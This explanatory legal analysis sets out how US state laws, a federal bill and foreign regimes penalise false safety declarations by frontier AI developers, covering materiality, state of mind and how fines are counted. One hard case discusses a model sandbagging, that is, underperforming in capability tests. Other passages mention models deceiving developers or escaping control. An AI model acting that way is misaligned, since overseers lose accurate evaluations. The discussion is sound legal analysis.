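# Penalties and personal liability for false declarations by AI developers

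## What AI developers declare and how the law can punish a false declaration

A development declaration is a statement that an AI developer makes to a public body, or publishes under a legal duty, about its models, the computing power it used to train them, its risk assessments, its safety practices or its safety incidents. Leading developers used to publish such material by choice. In the preambles to their laws, legislators in California and New York found that some developers published too little, and too inconsistently, for anyone to rely on it.

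Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring declarations, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois starts registering developers on the same day and adds its framework and audit duties a year later. No federal counterpart exists. A September 2026 explainer by the news outlet CNA found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Members of Congress have proposed such a duty in the FRONTIER bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according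 to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. A large frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the duties fall on these large developers, which must report on "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the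 model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

### What developers have to declare

The fullest statement of the duties in force is California's SB 53, which AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

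A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all of this in the "system card" that many of them already issue with a model.

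Developers also make two confidential declarations to government. The first summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. The second reports a critical safety incident. The state laws define such an incident as unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description and, in California and New York, whether internal use was involved.

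New York and Illinois also require registration. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the developer's business names, addresses, contacts and, if the company is privately held, every owner of 5 percent or more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

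| Declaration | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website, from 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | The public | The public | The public, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
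| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The Financial Services office, within 72 hours | The emergency agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Registration details | No duty | The Financial Services office, every two years | The emergency agency, every year |
| Independent audit report | No duty | No duty | The public, the emergency agency and the Attorney General, with redactions, from 2028 |

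If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline in all three states shrinks to 24 hours, and the developer must tell the appropriate authority, which may be the police. The federal bill would send incident reports, internal-risk summaries and registrations to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would probably also replace the state regimes. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary, notes that the sponsor's summary lists all three state laws among those the bill would override.

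### Why the recipient can seldom check

An invented case, which later sections return to, shows how one false number can appear to remove a developer's duty to make other declarations. A developer trains a model in two stages, using 0.9 × 10^26 operations in the original run and another 0.4 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning. The legal total is 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A regulator asks every company that trains large models for its total, and this developer reports 0.9 × 10^26. If it has no other model of that size, the reported figure places it outside the definition of a frontier developer. It then appears to owe no framework, risk summaries or incident reports.

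The case assumes that developers must declare a compute figure, but none of the state laws lists one among the required declarations. The compute threshold determines who must report, and each developer applies it to itself. New York and Illinois let their regulators prescribe the contents of the registration form, so regulators there could add a question about compute for companies that already register. California's legislators evidently saw the problem. They told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends changes to the definitions, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

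To contradict the figure of 0.9, the regulator would need the training logs, or records of how many chips ran and for how long. Those are on the developer's own systems or its cloud supplier's, as is the evidence for most other declarations. A summary of risk from internal use concerns models that outsiders may never have used, and if a model deceives its developer during internal work, the only witnesses are likely to be employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided that they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and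 internal-risk summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so rivals, journalists and academics who might spot an error cannot read them.

Sources disagree about how much verification the state laws provide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as leaving risk management to the companies, since they hold much of the expertise, and empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The law firm Akerman sees no clear mechanism yet, in California or New York, for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. The text of SB 53 supports Akerman's reading, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no express power to inspect a company or demand its logs. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, and its auditors will see unredacted material. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois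 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits.

Even an on-site auditor may not detect deliberate deception by a developer. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, to the highest, the only level at which the auditor can rule out deception about anything important. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, a regulator mostly has to take a declaration on trust, and the law helps mainly by threatening consequences if the declaration is found to be false.

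### The kinds of legal response

California, New York and Illinois all rely on a civil penalty, which a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without any criminal conviction. The Attorney General has to sue for it, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois also lets its emergency agency impose a smaller daily penalty for false registration details, after notice and a hearing. New York and Illinois expressly declined to create a private right of action, which would let people harmed by a violation sue under the act. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

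A prosecutor brings a criminal case, and a human defendant who loses may go to prison. The relevant crime here is knowingly making a false statement to a public authority, whether or not under oath. The penalty clauses of the three state laws do not include this crime. Under the terms of each act, however, its duties add to those under other law, so a prosecutor could still try to apply a general false-statement statute to the same document.

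The law treats a company as a person that can own property, owe money and commit crimes, but a court cannot imprison it. The states' civil penalties fall on the developer, which in practice means the company. In the invented case, the engineer who added up the operations, the manager who told her to leave out the second stage and the executive who signed the form would owe nothing under those clauses. The company would pay, and its shareholders would ultimately bear the loss. Under personal liability, one of those three people would have to pay instead, unless the company reimbursed them, which is called indemnification.

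A monetary penalty also does not produce the missing documents, but a court can require them by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A defendant who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Attorney General ask for a penalty and an injunction in the same action. In the example, a judge could then order the developer to correct the figure and publish the framework it had avoided publishing. The penalty clauses of the state laws provide only for money, although SB 53 allows injunctions under its protections for employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a danger or a violation.

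Some older federal powers may also apply. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive practices, which according to CNA could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Because these powers exist to protect consumers and investors, they would be an awkward fit for a false compute figure that misled only a regulator.

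### State of mind and burden of proof

Whether the developer in the example has broken a rule may depend on what someone there knew. Lawyers call this the state of mind and place it on a scale. Under strict liability, the wrong figure is enough. The developer is negligent if a careful person would have noticed that reinforcement learning counts towards the total, and reckless if someone there noticed that the figure might be wrong and filed it anyway. Knowledge requires that whoever supplied the figure knew the true total was 1.3 × 10^26, and wilfulness usually also requires that they knew the false statement was unlawful.

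The state laws prohibit certain "materially false or misleading" statements. "Material" means important enough to affect the decision of someone who relies on the statement. The prohibition does not mention knowledge, but an exception excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless developer can therefore still be penalized. The federal bill has the same exception, but its prohibition covers only what a developer says "knowingly" in the transparency report, so a careless false statement would not violate it. To decide what a company knew, a court has to attribute to it the knowledge of particular people. If one team ran the reinforcement learning and another filled in the form, perhaps nobody who handled the form knew the true total.

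The burden of proof determines who must persuade the court and how strong their proof must be. In an ordinary civil case, the party bringing the claim must show that it is more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence, another civil standard, lies between the two. Under SB 53's rules on retaliation, an employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that the protected report contributed to the employer's action against them. The burden then shifts to the developer, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. This shift matters when one side holds all the records.

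In a case about a false declaration, the developer nearly always holds the evidence. To win a civil penalty, the Attorney General needs enough of the logs to show that the declared figure of 0.9 was wrong. To convict the executive, a prosecutor needs the logs and must also prove beyond reasonable doubt what the executive knew when signing, probably through internal messages or a colleague's testimony. The sanctions a person would fear most therefore require the most evidence from inside the company.

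If the developer had declared the true figure of 1.3 instead of 0.9, it would have had to publish a framework and summarise its risk tests. It might also have had to delay a release while a competitor went ahead. By declaring 0.9, it risks a penalty of uncertain size that may never come. Are any of these sanctions, alone or together, enough to make declaring 1.3 the better choice?

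## When a declaration counts as false

Before a court can impose any sanction, someone has to show that the declaration was false in the statute's sense. In the invented case, a developer that used 1.3 × 10^26 operations told a regulator that it had used 0.9 × 10^26. The figure is wrong, but most of the clauses that prohibit false statements by AI developers would not cover it, because they concern statements about risk and a compute total is not obviously a statement about risk.

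### The wording of the laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about their implementation of, or compliance with, their safety frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same core phrase and exception, and defines catastrophic risk in the same terms.

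New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, barred developers from "knowingly" making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the act, in the National Law Review's paraphrase. When she signed it, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on a replacement modelled on California's law, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's false-statement clause almost word for word.

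Under the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer writing a transparency report may not knowingly "make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that the report must cover. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a Commission request.

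| Clause | Statements covered | Must the falsehood be material? | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the safety framework | Yes | None named, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| New York as first signed | Documents produced under the act | Yes, at least for misleading statements | Knowledge |
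| FRONTIER bill, transparency report | Subjects the report must cover | No | Knowledge, with the same exemption as California |
| FRONTIER bill, reply to an outside verifier | The reply itself | Yes | None named |
| Registration, New York as amended and FRONTIER bill | The registration statement | No | None named |
| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests | No | Intention or negligence |

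Under New York's revised wording, the Attorney General no longer has to prove knowledge, and the clause extends beyond official documents to statements such as those in a blog post or an interview. But it now covers only a few subjects, whereas the first version covered anything in a document the act required.

### Untruth, omission and materiality

The state clauses depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk", so they leave out many statements that a reader might call AI safety claims. The definition covers only mass-casualty or billion-dollar incidents, so a developer's false statement that its chatbot never encourages self-harm probably falls outside it. The definition also excludes risk from information that people can already find, in much the same form, outside AI models.

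A statement can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. California's clause requires a statement, so silence does not violate it. But California separately penalises a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", and a report that omits a required item is arguably not compliant. New York's first version explicitly mentioned omissions. The European word "incomplete" has a similar effect, although completeness there depends on what the Commission asked. The federal phrase "convey a false impression" seems broad enough to cover a misleading chart or selection of results.

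None of the American texts defines "material", so a court would probably apply the usual test of whether the falsehood could affect a decision. The test is easy to apply when an agency grants or refuses a licence, but California's Office of Emergency Services grants nothing to AI developers, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release. A developer accused of falsifying a summary of internal risk could therefore argue that the truth would not have changed anything the office did. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that courts must construe the act liberally in light of its purposes, which include alerting policymakers to serious risks. The federal transparency clause avoids this argument by omitting the word "material", but it therefore also covers trivial errors that the developer made knowingly.

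### State of mind and the good-faith exception

California's exception covers a statement only if it was made in good faith, meaning the speaker believed it, and was reasonable, meaning a careful developer in the same position would have believed it too. In effect, California penalises negligence, although the clause never uses the word. The act does not specify who must prove that a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable, although it does assign the burden of proof in its rules on retaliation against employees. Courts will therefore have to decide, and they often place the burden on the party that claims an exception.

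Legislators added the exception late, as a concession. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved it 10 to 0. Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, and lowered the maximum penalty. The analysis still lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill.

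By its terms, the good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on false statements. The act also penalises failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework, and none of these violations has such an exception. An Attorney General who could not disprove a developer's good faith might therefore argue instead that a false risk summary is a non-compliant document. The developer would reply that this makes the exception pointless, and a court might well agree.

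The federal bill has the same good-faith exception, but it covers only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate, and a developer can seldom make such a statement in good faith. The exception might protect a deliberately rounded figure, or a summary that gives a wrong impression because the developer removed details for national security reasons.

### What the federal clause leaves out

The FRONTIER bill's rule against false impressions covers only the transparency report. The bill has no false-statement clause for the incident reports it requires within 72 hours, the summaries of internal risk it requires every three months, or the published safety framework.

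The U.S. House of Representatives bill penalises false information in a registration statement and does not mention whether the filer knew it was false. It also requires "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. They must send the government a report on the findings, and a "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report brings a civil penalty. The bill prohibits verifiers from "knowingly" making such a misrepresentation but omits that word for developers, which suggests that a developer could be liable even if it did not know of the misrepresentation.

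The bill penalises any violation of its reporting section, so the Attorney General could argue that an incident report with invented facts is not the report the bill requires. The argument is weak, because the drafters wrote a false-statement rule for one document and could have extended it to the others. A general criminal statute on false statements might apply, but it requires proof of a guilty mind.

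The state clauses cover more documents. They apply to statements about catastrophic risk or its management in any document, including a confidential one. If Congress passed the bill and it displaced the state laws, that could remove the only civil false-statement clauses written for AI developers that now cover false incident reports.

### Six hard cases

In each of the following cases, the company faces the penalty. In California and New York, the main penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

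**A compute estimate that is 30 percent too low.** Suppose the invented developer made an honest mistake. Its engineers estimated the total from chip counts and running times, and their figure was about 30 percent too low, roughly the gap between 1.3 × 10^26 and 0.9 × 10^26. An error of that size changes the developer's legal position only if the true total is between 1.0 × 10^26 and about 1.43 × 10^26, because 70 percent of 1.43 is 1.0. A developer that had used 2 × 10^26 would report 1.4 × 10^26 and remain above the 10^26 threshold.

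The false-statement clauses in California's law and New York's amended law probably do not apply, since the compute figure is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The developer may still be liable, because its duty to publish a framework depends on the compute it used, whatever figure it reported. If it publishes no framework, the good-faith exception does not protect it. An honest arithmetical error could therefore lead to a penalty, even though an honest, reasonable error about a model's danger would not. The court could still consider honesty when it sets the amount, which depends on the severity of the violation.

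The federal bill works in much the same way. It does not require the transparency report to state compute, but a large developer that fails to register is liable whatever it believed. New York's first version would not have penalized the error as a false statement, because nobody knew the figure was wrong. In Europe the figure would be "incorrect" if the Commission had asked for it, and liability would depend on whether the engineers had been negligent. The error would matter less there, because 0.9 × 10^26 operations is nine times the EU's default threshold for models posing systemic risk, which is 10^25 according to the California committee's analysis.

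Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, and its transparency report describes only the eight with reassuring results. Every sentence in the report is true, but the report is misleading about catastrophic risk. A developer that chose the eight deliberately cannot claim good faith, so it is liable in California, and in New York under either version of the state's law. It is also liable under the federal bill, because it knowingly conveyed a false impression. In Europe, liability depends on what the Commission asked for. If it asked for all the results, an answer that gives only eight is incomplete.

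A shrewder developer would write its framework so that only those eight tests count as official assessments and the other two count as exploratory research. The state laws and the federal bill require developers to report on the assessments they conducted under their frameworks. A report headed "results of the assessments in our framework" would then include everything its heading describes. It could still be misleading if readers would take it as a full account of what the company knew.

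The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that model cards, the reports that describe a model at release, vary so much in depth that they can create a "false impression" that some models are safer than others. A thin card can make a model look safer than a more candid developer's model, even if no sentence in the card is misleading. SB 53 encourages developers to match the best industry practice in these reports but does not require it.

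If a developer's framework promises "appropriate mitigations where warranted", the developer can hardly violate it, so a later claim to have complied is rarely false. A precise framework creates more ways to be penalised, both for departing from it and for misdescribing the departure, so the law gives a cautious company a reason to be vague.

California's main safeguard is that the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten listed topics, but according to the committee's analysis, the law sets no standards for those disclosures. Amended New York law requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", which gives the Attorney General a better argument that a vague document does not comply. The New York regulator can also write more specific rules. The federal bill would go further by ordering the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements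 for frameworks. In all three systems, the allegation would be that the document is inadequate, since the developer has not lied. In Europe, a vague answer to a precise request might count as incomplete.

**A true statement can become outdated.** Suppose a developer reports in March that its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, and by June users have found a way around them. The report was accurate when the company published it, and none of the American laws requires another transparency report until the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. But if an executive repeats the 99 percent claim in July, that is a new statement, which California and New York could penalise. The federal clause could not, because the claim was not made in a transparency report. Under the EU clause, whether an answer is false would normally depend on the facts at the time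 the company gave it.

The duty to correct varies by document. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing an incident report "may" amend it. New York's registration rules are stricter. A developer must renew its statement when the information materially changes, and the penalty grows each day false information goes uncorrected. Under the federal bill, a verifier would have seven days to tell the government after finding that a very large developer's earlier representation is no longer accurate. That duty would keep old claims under review, but only those that very large developers made in reply to an assessment.

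**A model that underperforms in tests.** Some models may score below their real ability when their developers test them, which researchers call sandbagging. A company that trusted such results would mistakenly report that its model could not help with a biological weapon. The company would not be liable under the FRONTIER clause or New York's first version, because it did not know its report was false. In California, in Europe and under New York's current text, liability would depend on how carefully the company had checked.

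A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. SB 53 requires every large developer's framework to address the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and the committee's analysis quotes a warning from the governor's expert working group that capable systems may learn to deceive. But the analysis also describes "considerable disagreement among experts" about the extent of the danger. A company that had used the best available checks for sandbagging would probably have acted reasonably even if they failed, and the standard would rise as the checks improved.

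After discovering the problem, the company might also have to report it as a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this test was designed to measure biological knowledge. If the underperformance met the rest of the definition, the company would have to report it in California and New York, even though no rule required it to correct the original report.

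Knowledge may be split among a company's employees. Suppose one team knows that a test went badly, and another knows that the transparency report will describe all tests as satisfactory but has not seen the result. Nobody knows both facts. This case is easy under California's clause, because a company that publishes a safety claim without asking the people who ran the tests has not acted reasonably. The result would be the same under New York's amended law, and in Europe the failure to ask looks negligent.

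The knowledge standards in the FRONTIER bill and New York's first version are much harder to apply. American courts have disagreed about whether they may combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company. If they may not, the company escapes liability. SB 53 could reduce this difficulty because it requires large developers to give employees who work on safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and violations. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. If an engineer used the channel to report the bad test, the company's leaders would soon have both pieces of information.

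### Strict liability or knowledge

Strict liability would be the easiest rule to enforce, because the Attorney General would have to prove only that a statement was wrong. The developer is also the party best placed to prevent the error. There are few objections to the rule for facts that a company can count or look up, such as its owners or its total compute. New York's amended act and the FRONTIER bill both adopt strict liability for registration details.

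The objection is much stronger for statements about risk. "The model does not materially help a novice make a pathogen" is a conclusion from imperfect tests, and a competent team may get it wrong. If every wrong conclusion brought a penalty, developers would resort to ranges, caveats and generalities. They might also run the minimum number of tests, so that fewer conclusions could turn out wrong.

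A knowledge standard protects honest scientists, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid learning about risks. Suppose a developer suspects that an extra test might show its model can help build a weapon. If it runs the test and the result is bad, it must either disclose the result, and perhaps delay the release, or knowingly hide it. If it skips the test, it can truthfully report that its assessments found no such ability. California's expert working group compared AI disclosure to the history of the tobacco industry, which the committee's analysis describes as concealing its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A knowledge standard covers a company that did the research and hid it, but not one that deliberately avoided commissioning it.

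Courts often treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. This rule helps only if someone can prove that the person suspected the truth and decided not to check, which again requires internal messages or a witness. Mandatory testing would help more, but under the state laws each developer largely writes its own testing commitments.

California's negligence-like rule avoids the worst of both problems because it penalises careless mistakes but excuses careful ones. Its weakness is that a field this young has few settled standards for what counts as "reasonable". A court would probably judge a developer's conduct after something had gone wrong, when warning signs are easier to see. It might also compare the developer with others, and if they all test badly, bad testing may look reasonable. Regulators can correct for this by defining good practice in advance.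 New York's regulator has broad power to make rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine note that California's agency does not.

A sensible law would apply strict liability to facts a company can count, a negligence standard to judgements about risk, and a knowledge standard to the harshest sanctions, such as prison. New York's amended act already comes close to this for civil liability. The FRONTIER bill instead requires knowledge for false statements in the public risk report, the document for which a developer has most to gain from not running the test.

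## Fines for false declarations in AI laws

In California, New York and Illinois, an AI developer faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first false declaration. In the European Union, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. What a developer could actually owe depends on which companies the law covers, which false statements it penalizes and how a court counts violations. The FRONTIER bill in Congress has the same $1 million ceiling as the state laws, but it counts each day of a continuing violation as a new one, so the maximum for a violation that lasted a year could be 365 times as high.

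### The penalty clauses

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large frontier developer liable for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty covers prohibited statements, missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own safety framework. The section sets no minimum, and the only factor it lists for determining the amount is "the severity of the violation".

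New York's legislature copied California's list of failures but allowed fines of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois has the same maximum fines for first and later violations, and a developer's failure to hire the required auditor counts as a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the amounts and adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce them.

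New York and Illinois have a second, much smaller penalty for registration statements. New York's Financial Services office can impose it after notice and a hearing, without suing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the amount as $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus a sum equal to the unpaid fees that finance the office. The same clause covers a developer that files false information. Illinois's emergency agency can charge up to $1,000 a day.

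The EU AI Act ties its maximum fines for false information to a company's worldwide annual revenue. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling for companies with revenue above €500 million. Article 99(5) sets a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for false information that a company gives to national authorities or to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. A developer answering the Commission's questions about a frontier model falls under Article 101, but Article 99(5) would apply if the same company also sold a recruitment system, for example, and misled a national regulator about it.

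China has specific penalties for false filings, but they are light. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to file details of any service that could sway public opinion, and its 2023 rules on generative AI extended that duty to chatbots. If a company uses false material to obtain its filing, regulators can cancel the filing and issue a warning. In serious cases, they can also suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000).

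South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to send the science ministry the results of their risk management. The act allows fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but does not list a false submission among the grounds for one. The ministry would first have to order the company to correct the problem and could fine it only for disobeying that order. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

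| Law or bill | Companies covered | Falsehood covered | Ceiling | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Material falsehoods about catastrophic risk or the safety framework; non-compliant documents | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
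| New York, registration | Developers that must register | False information in the statement | $1,000 a day | Financial Services office | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Illinois, registration | Large frontier developers | False information in the statement | $1,000 a day | Emergency agency | 1 January 2027 |
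| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Companies that answer national authorities or certifiers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies | 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million | National authorities | 2 August 2025 |
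| China, algorithm rules | Providers of services that could sway public opinion | False material in a filing | 100,000 yuan | Internet regulators | 1 March 2022 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | None directly, only disobeying a corrective order | 30 million won | Science ministry | 22 January 2026 |
| FRONTIER bill, transparency report | All frontier developers | Knowing falsehoods in the report | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. and participating state Attorneys General | Proposal |
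| FRONTIER bill, registration | Large developers as the bill defines them | False information in the statement | $10,000 a day | The same | Proposal |
| FRONTIER bill, reply to a verifier's assessment | Very large developers | Material misrepresentation or omission | $1 million per violation per day | The same | Proposal |

### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House of Representatives bill still in committee, defines a large developer differently from the states. The developer must have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years, so the definition covers a well-funded laboratory that has sold very little. Unlike the bill's other penalties, the penalty for false registration information is a flat $10,000 a day, which a judge could not lower for a trivial mistake. The largest civil penalty, $10 million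 a day, is for disobeying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Wilful disobedience would be a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

State Attorneys General could opt in to enforcing the federal act. A participating state could sue for the $1 million daily penalty after notifying the federal government. A federal lawsuit would block any new state suit over the same violation and suspend one already under way, so the two governments could not both collect the penalty.

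In return, the bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the bill targets the three existing state laws, but California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not "new". A court might give the summary little weight if the statute's text contradicted it, but the text is ambiguous, and the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them suggests that Congress meant to include existing ones. State laws that apply to every business, such as those against fraud, would remain in force.

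The bill would leave a gap between state and federal requirements. It gives no later start date for its ban on state laws, so the ban would apply from the day the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange a first audit, and the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Until the federal framework was due, a developer could drop its California framework without penalty. Congress could prevent this by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

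A rival Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a minimum penalty instead of a maximum. It would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it failed to take part in a federal testing programme or to hand over information the programme requested. A developer that gave a false compute figure would face that penalty only if a court decided that giving false information counted as failing to hand it over.

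The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains no penalties. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it against a company that falsely claimed to comply.

### How to count violations

None of the three state acts defines what counts as a single violation. Suppose the developer that reported eight reassuring tests and left out two alarming ones keeps its transparency report online for 200 days, and 5,000 people read it. California's maximum fine would be $1 million if the whole report counts as one violation, $200 million if each day counts as a separate violation, and $5 billion if each reader does.

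The wording of California's clause supports counting few violations. It penalises a developer that "makes a statement", and a company makes a statement once, when it publishes it, however long the page stays up. The Attorney General could reach a somewhat higher count by treating each false claim in the report, and each later repetition in a blog post or interview, as a separate violation. Five false claims, each repeated once, would make ten violations, with a maximum penalty of $10 million. The Attorney General might also argue that a false report is both a prohibited statement and a non-compliant document, although a court would be reluctant to penalise the same words twice.

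Counting violations by the number of readers has a precedent in California. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation of the consumer-protection laws for each person who heard the misrepresentations, regardless of how many the seller made to that person. But those laws capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, and the victims were customers who might have lost money. With a cap 400 times higher and readers who mostly lost nothing, the same method would produce fines that no court is likely to impose, since the federal and state constitutions both forbid excessive fines. Counting by reader would not increase the fine for a false confidential summary, because only the agency receives it.

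Daily counting is also hard to justify under state law. New York's legislators included a daily penalty in the registration clause but not in the main penalty clause of the same act, and a judge would probably conclude that they left it out on purpose. In both New York and Illinois, it is also unclear what counts as a "subsequent" violation. If the Attorney General proves four violations in one lawsuit, the last three might each carry the $3 million ceiling, for a total of up to $10 million. Or "subsequent" might mean a violation that a company commits after a court has penalised it, in which case the total is up to $4 million. The higher ceiling makes most sense as a punishment for companies that ignore a first judgment, but the New York text does not require an earlier judgment.

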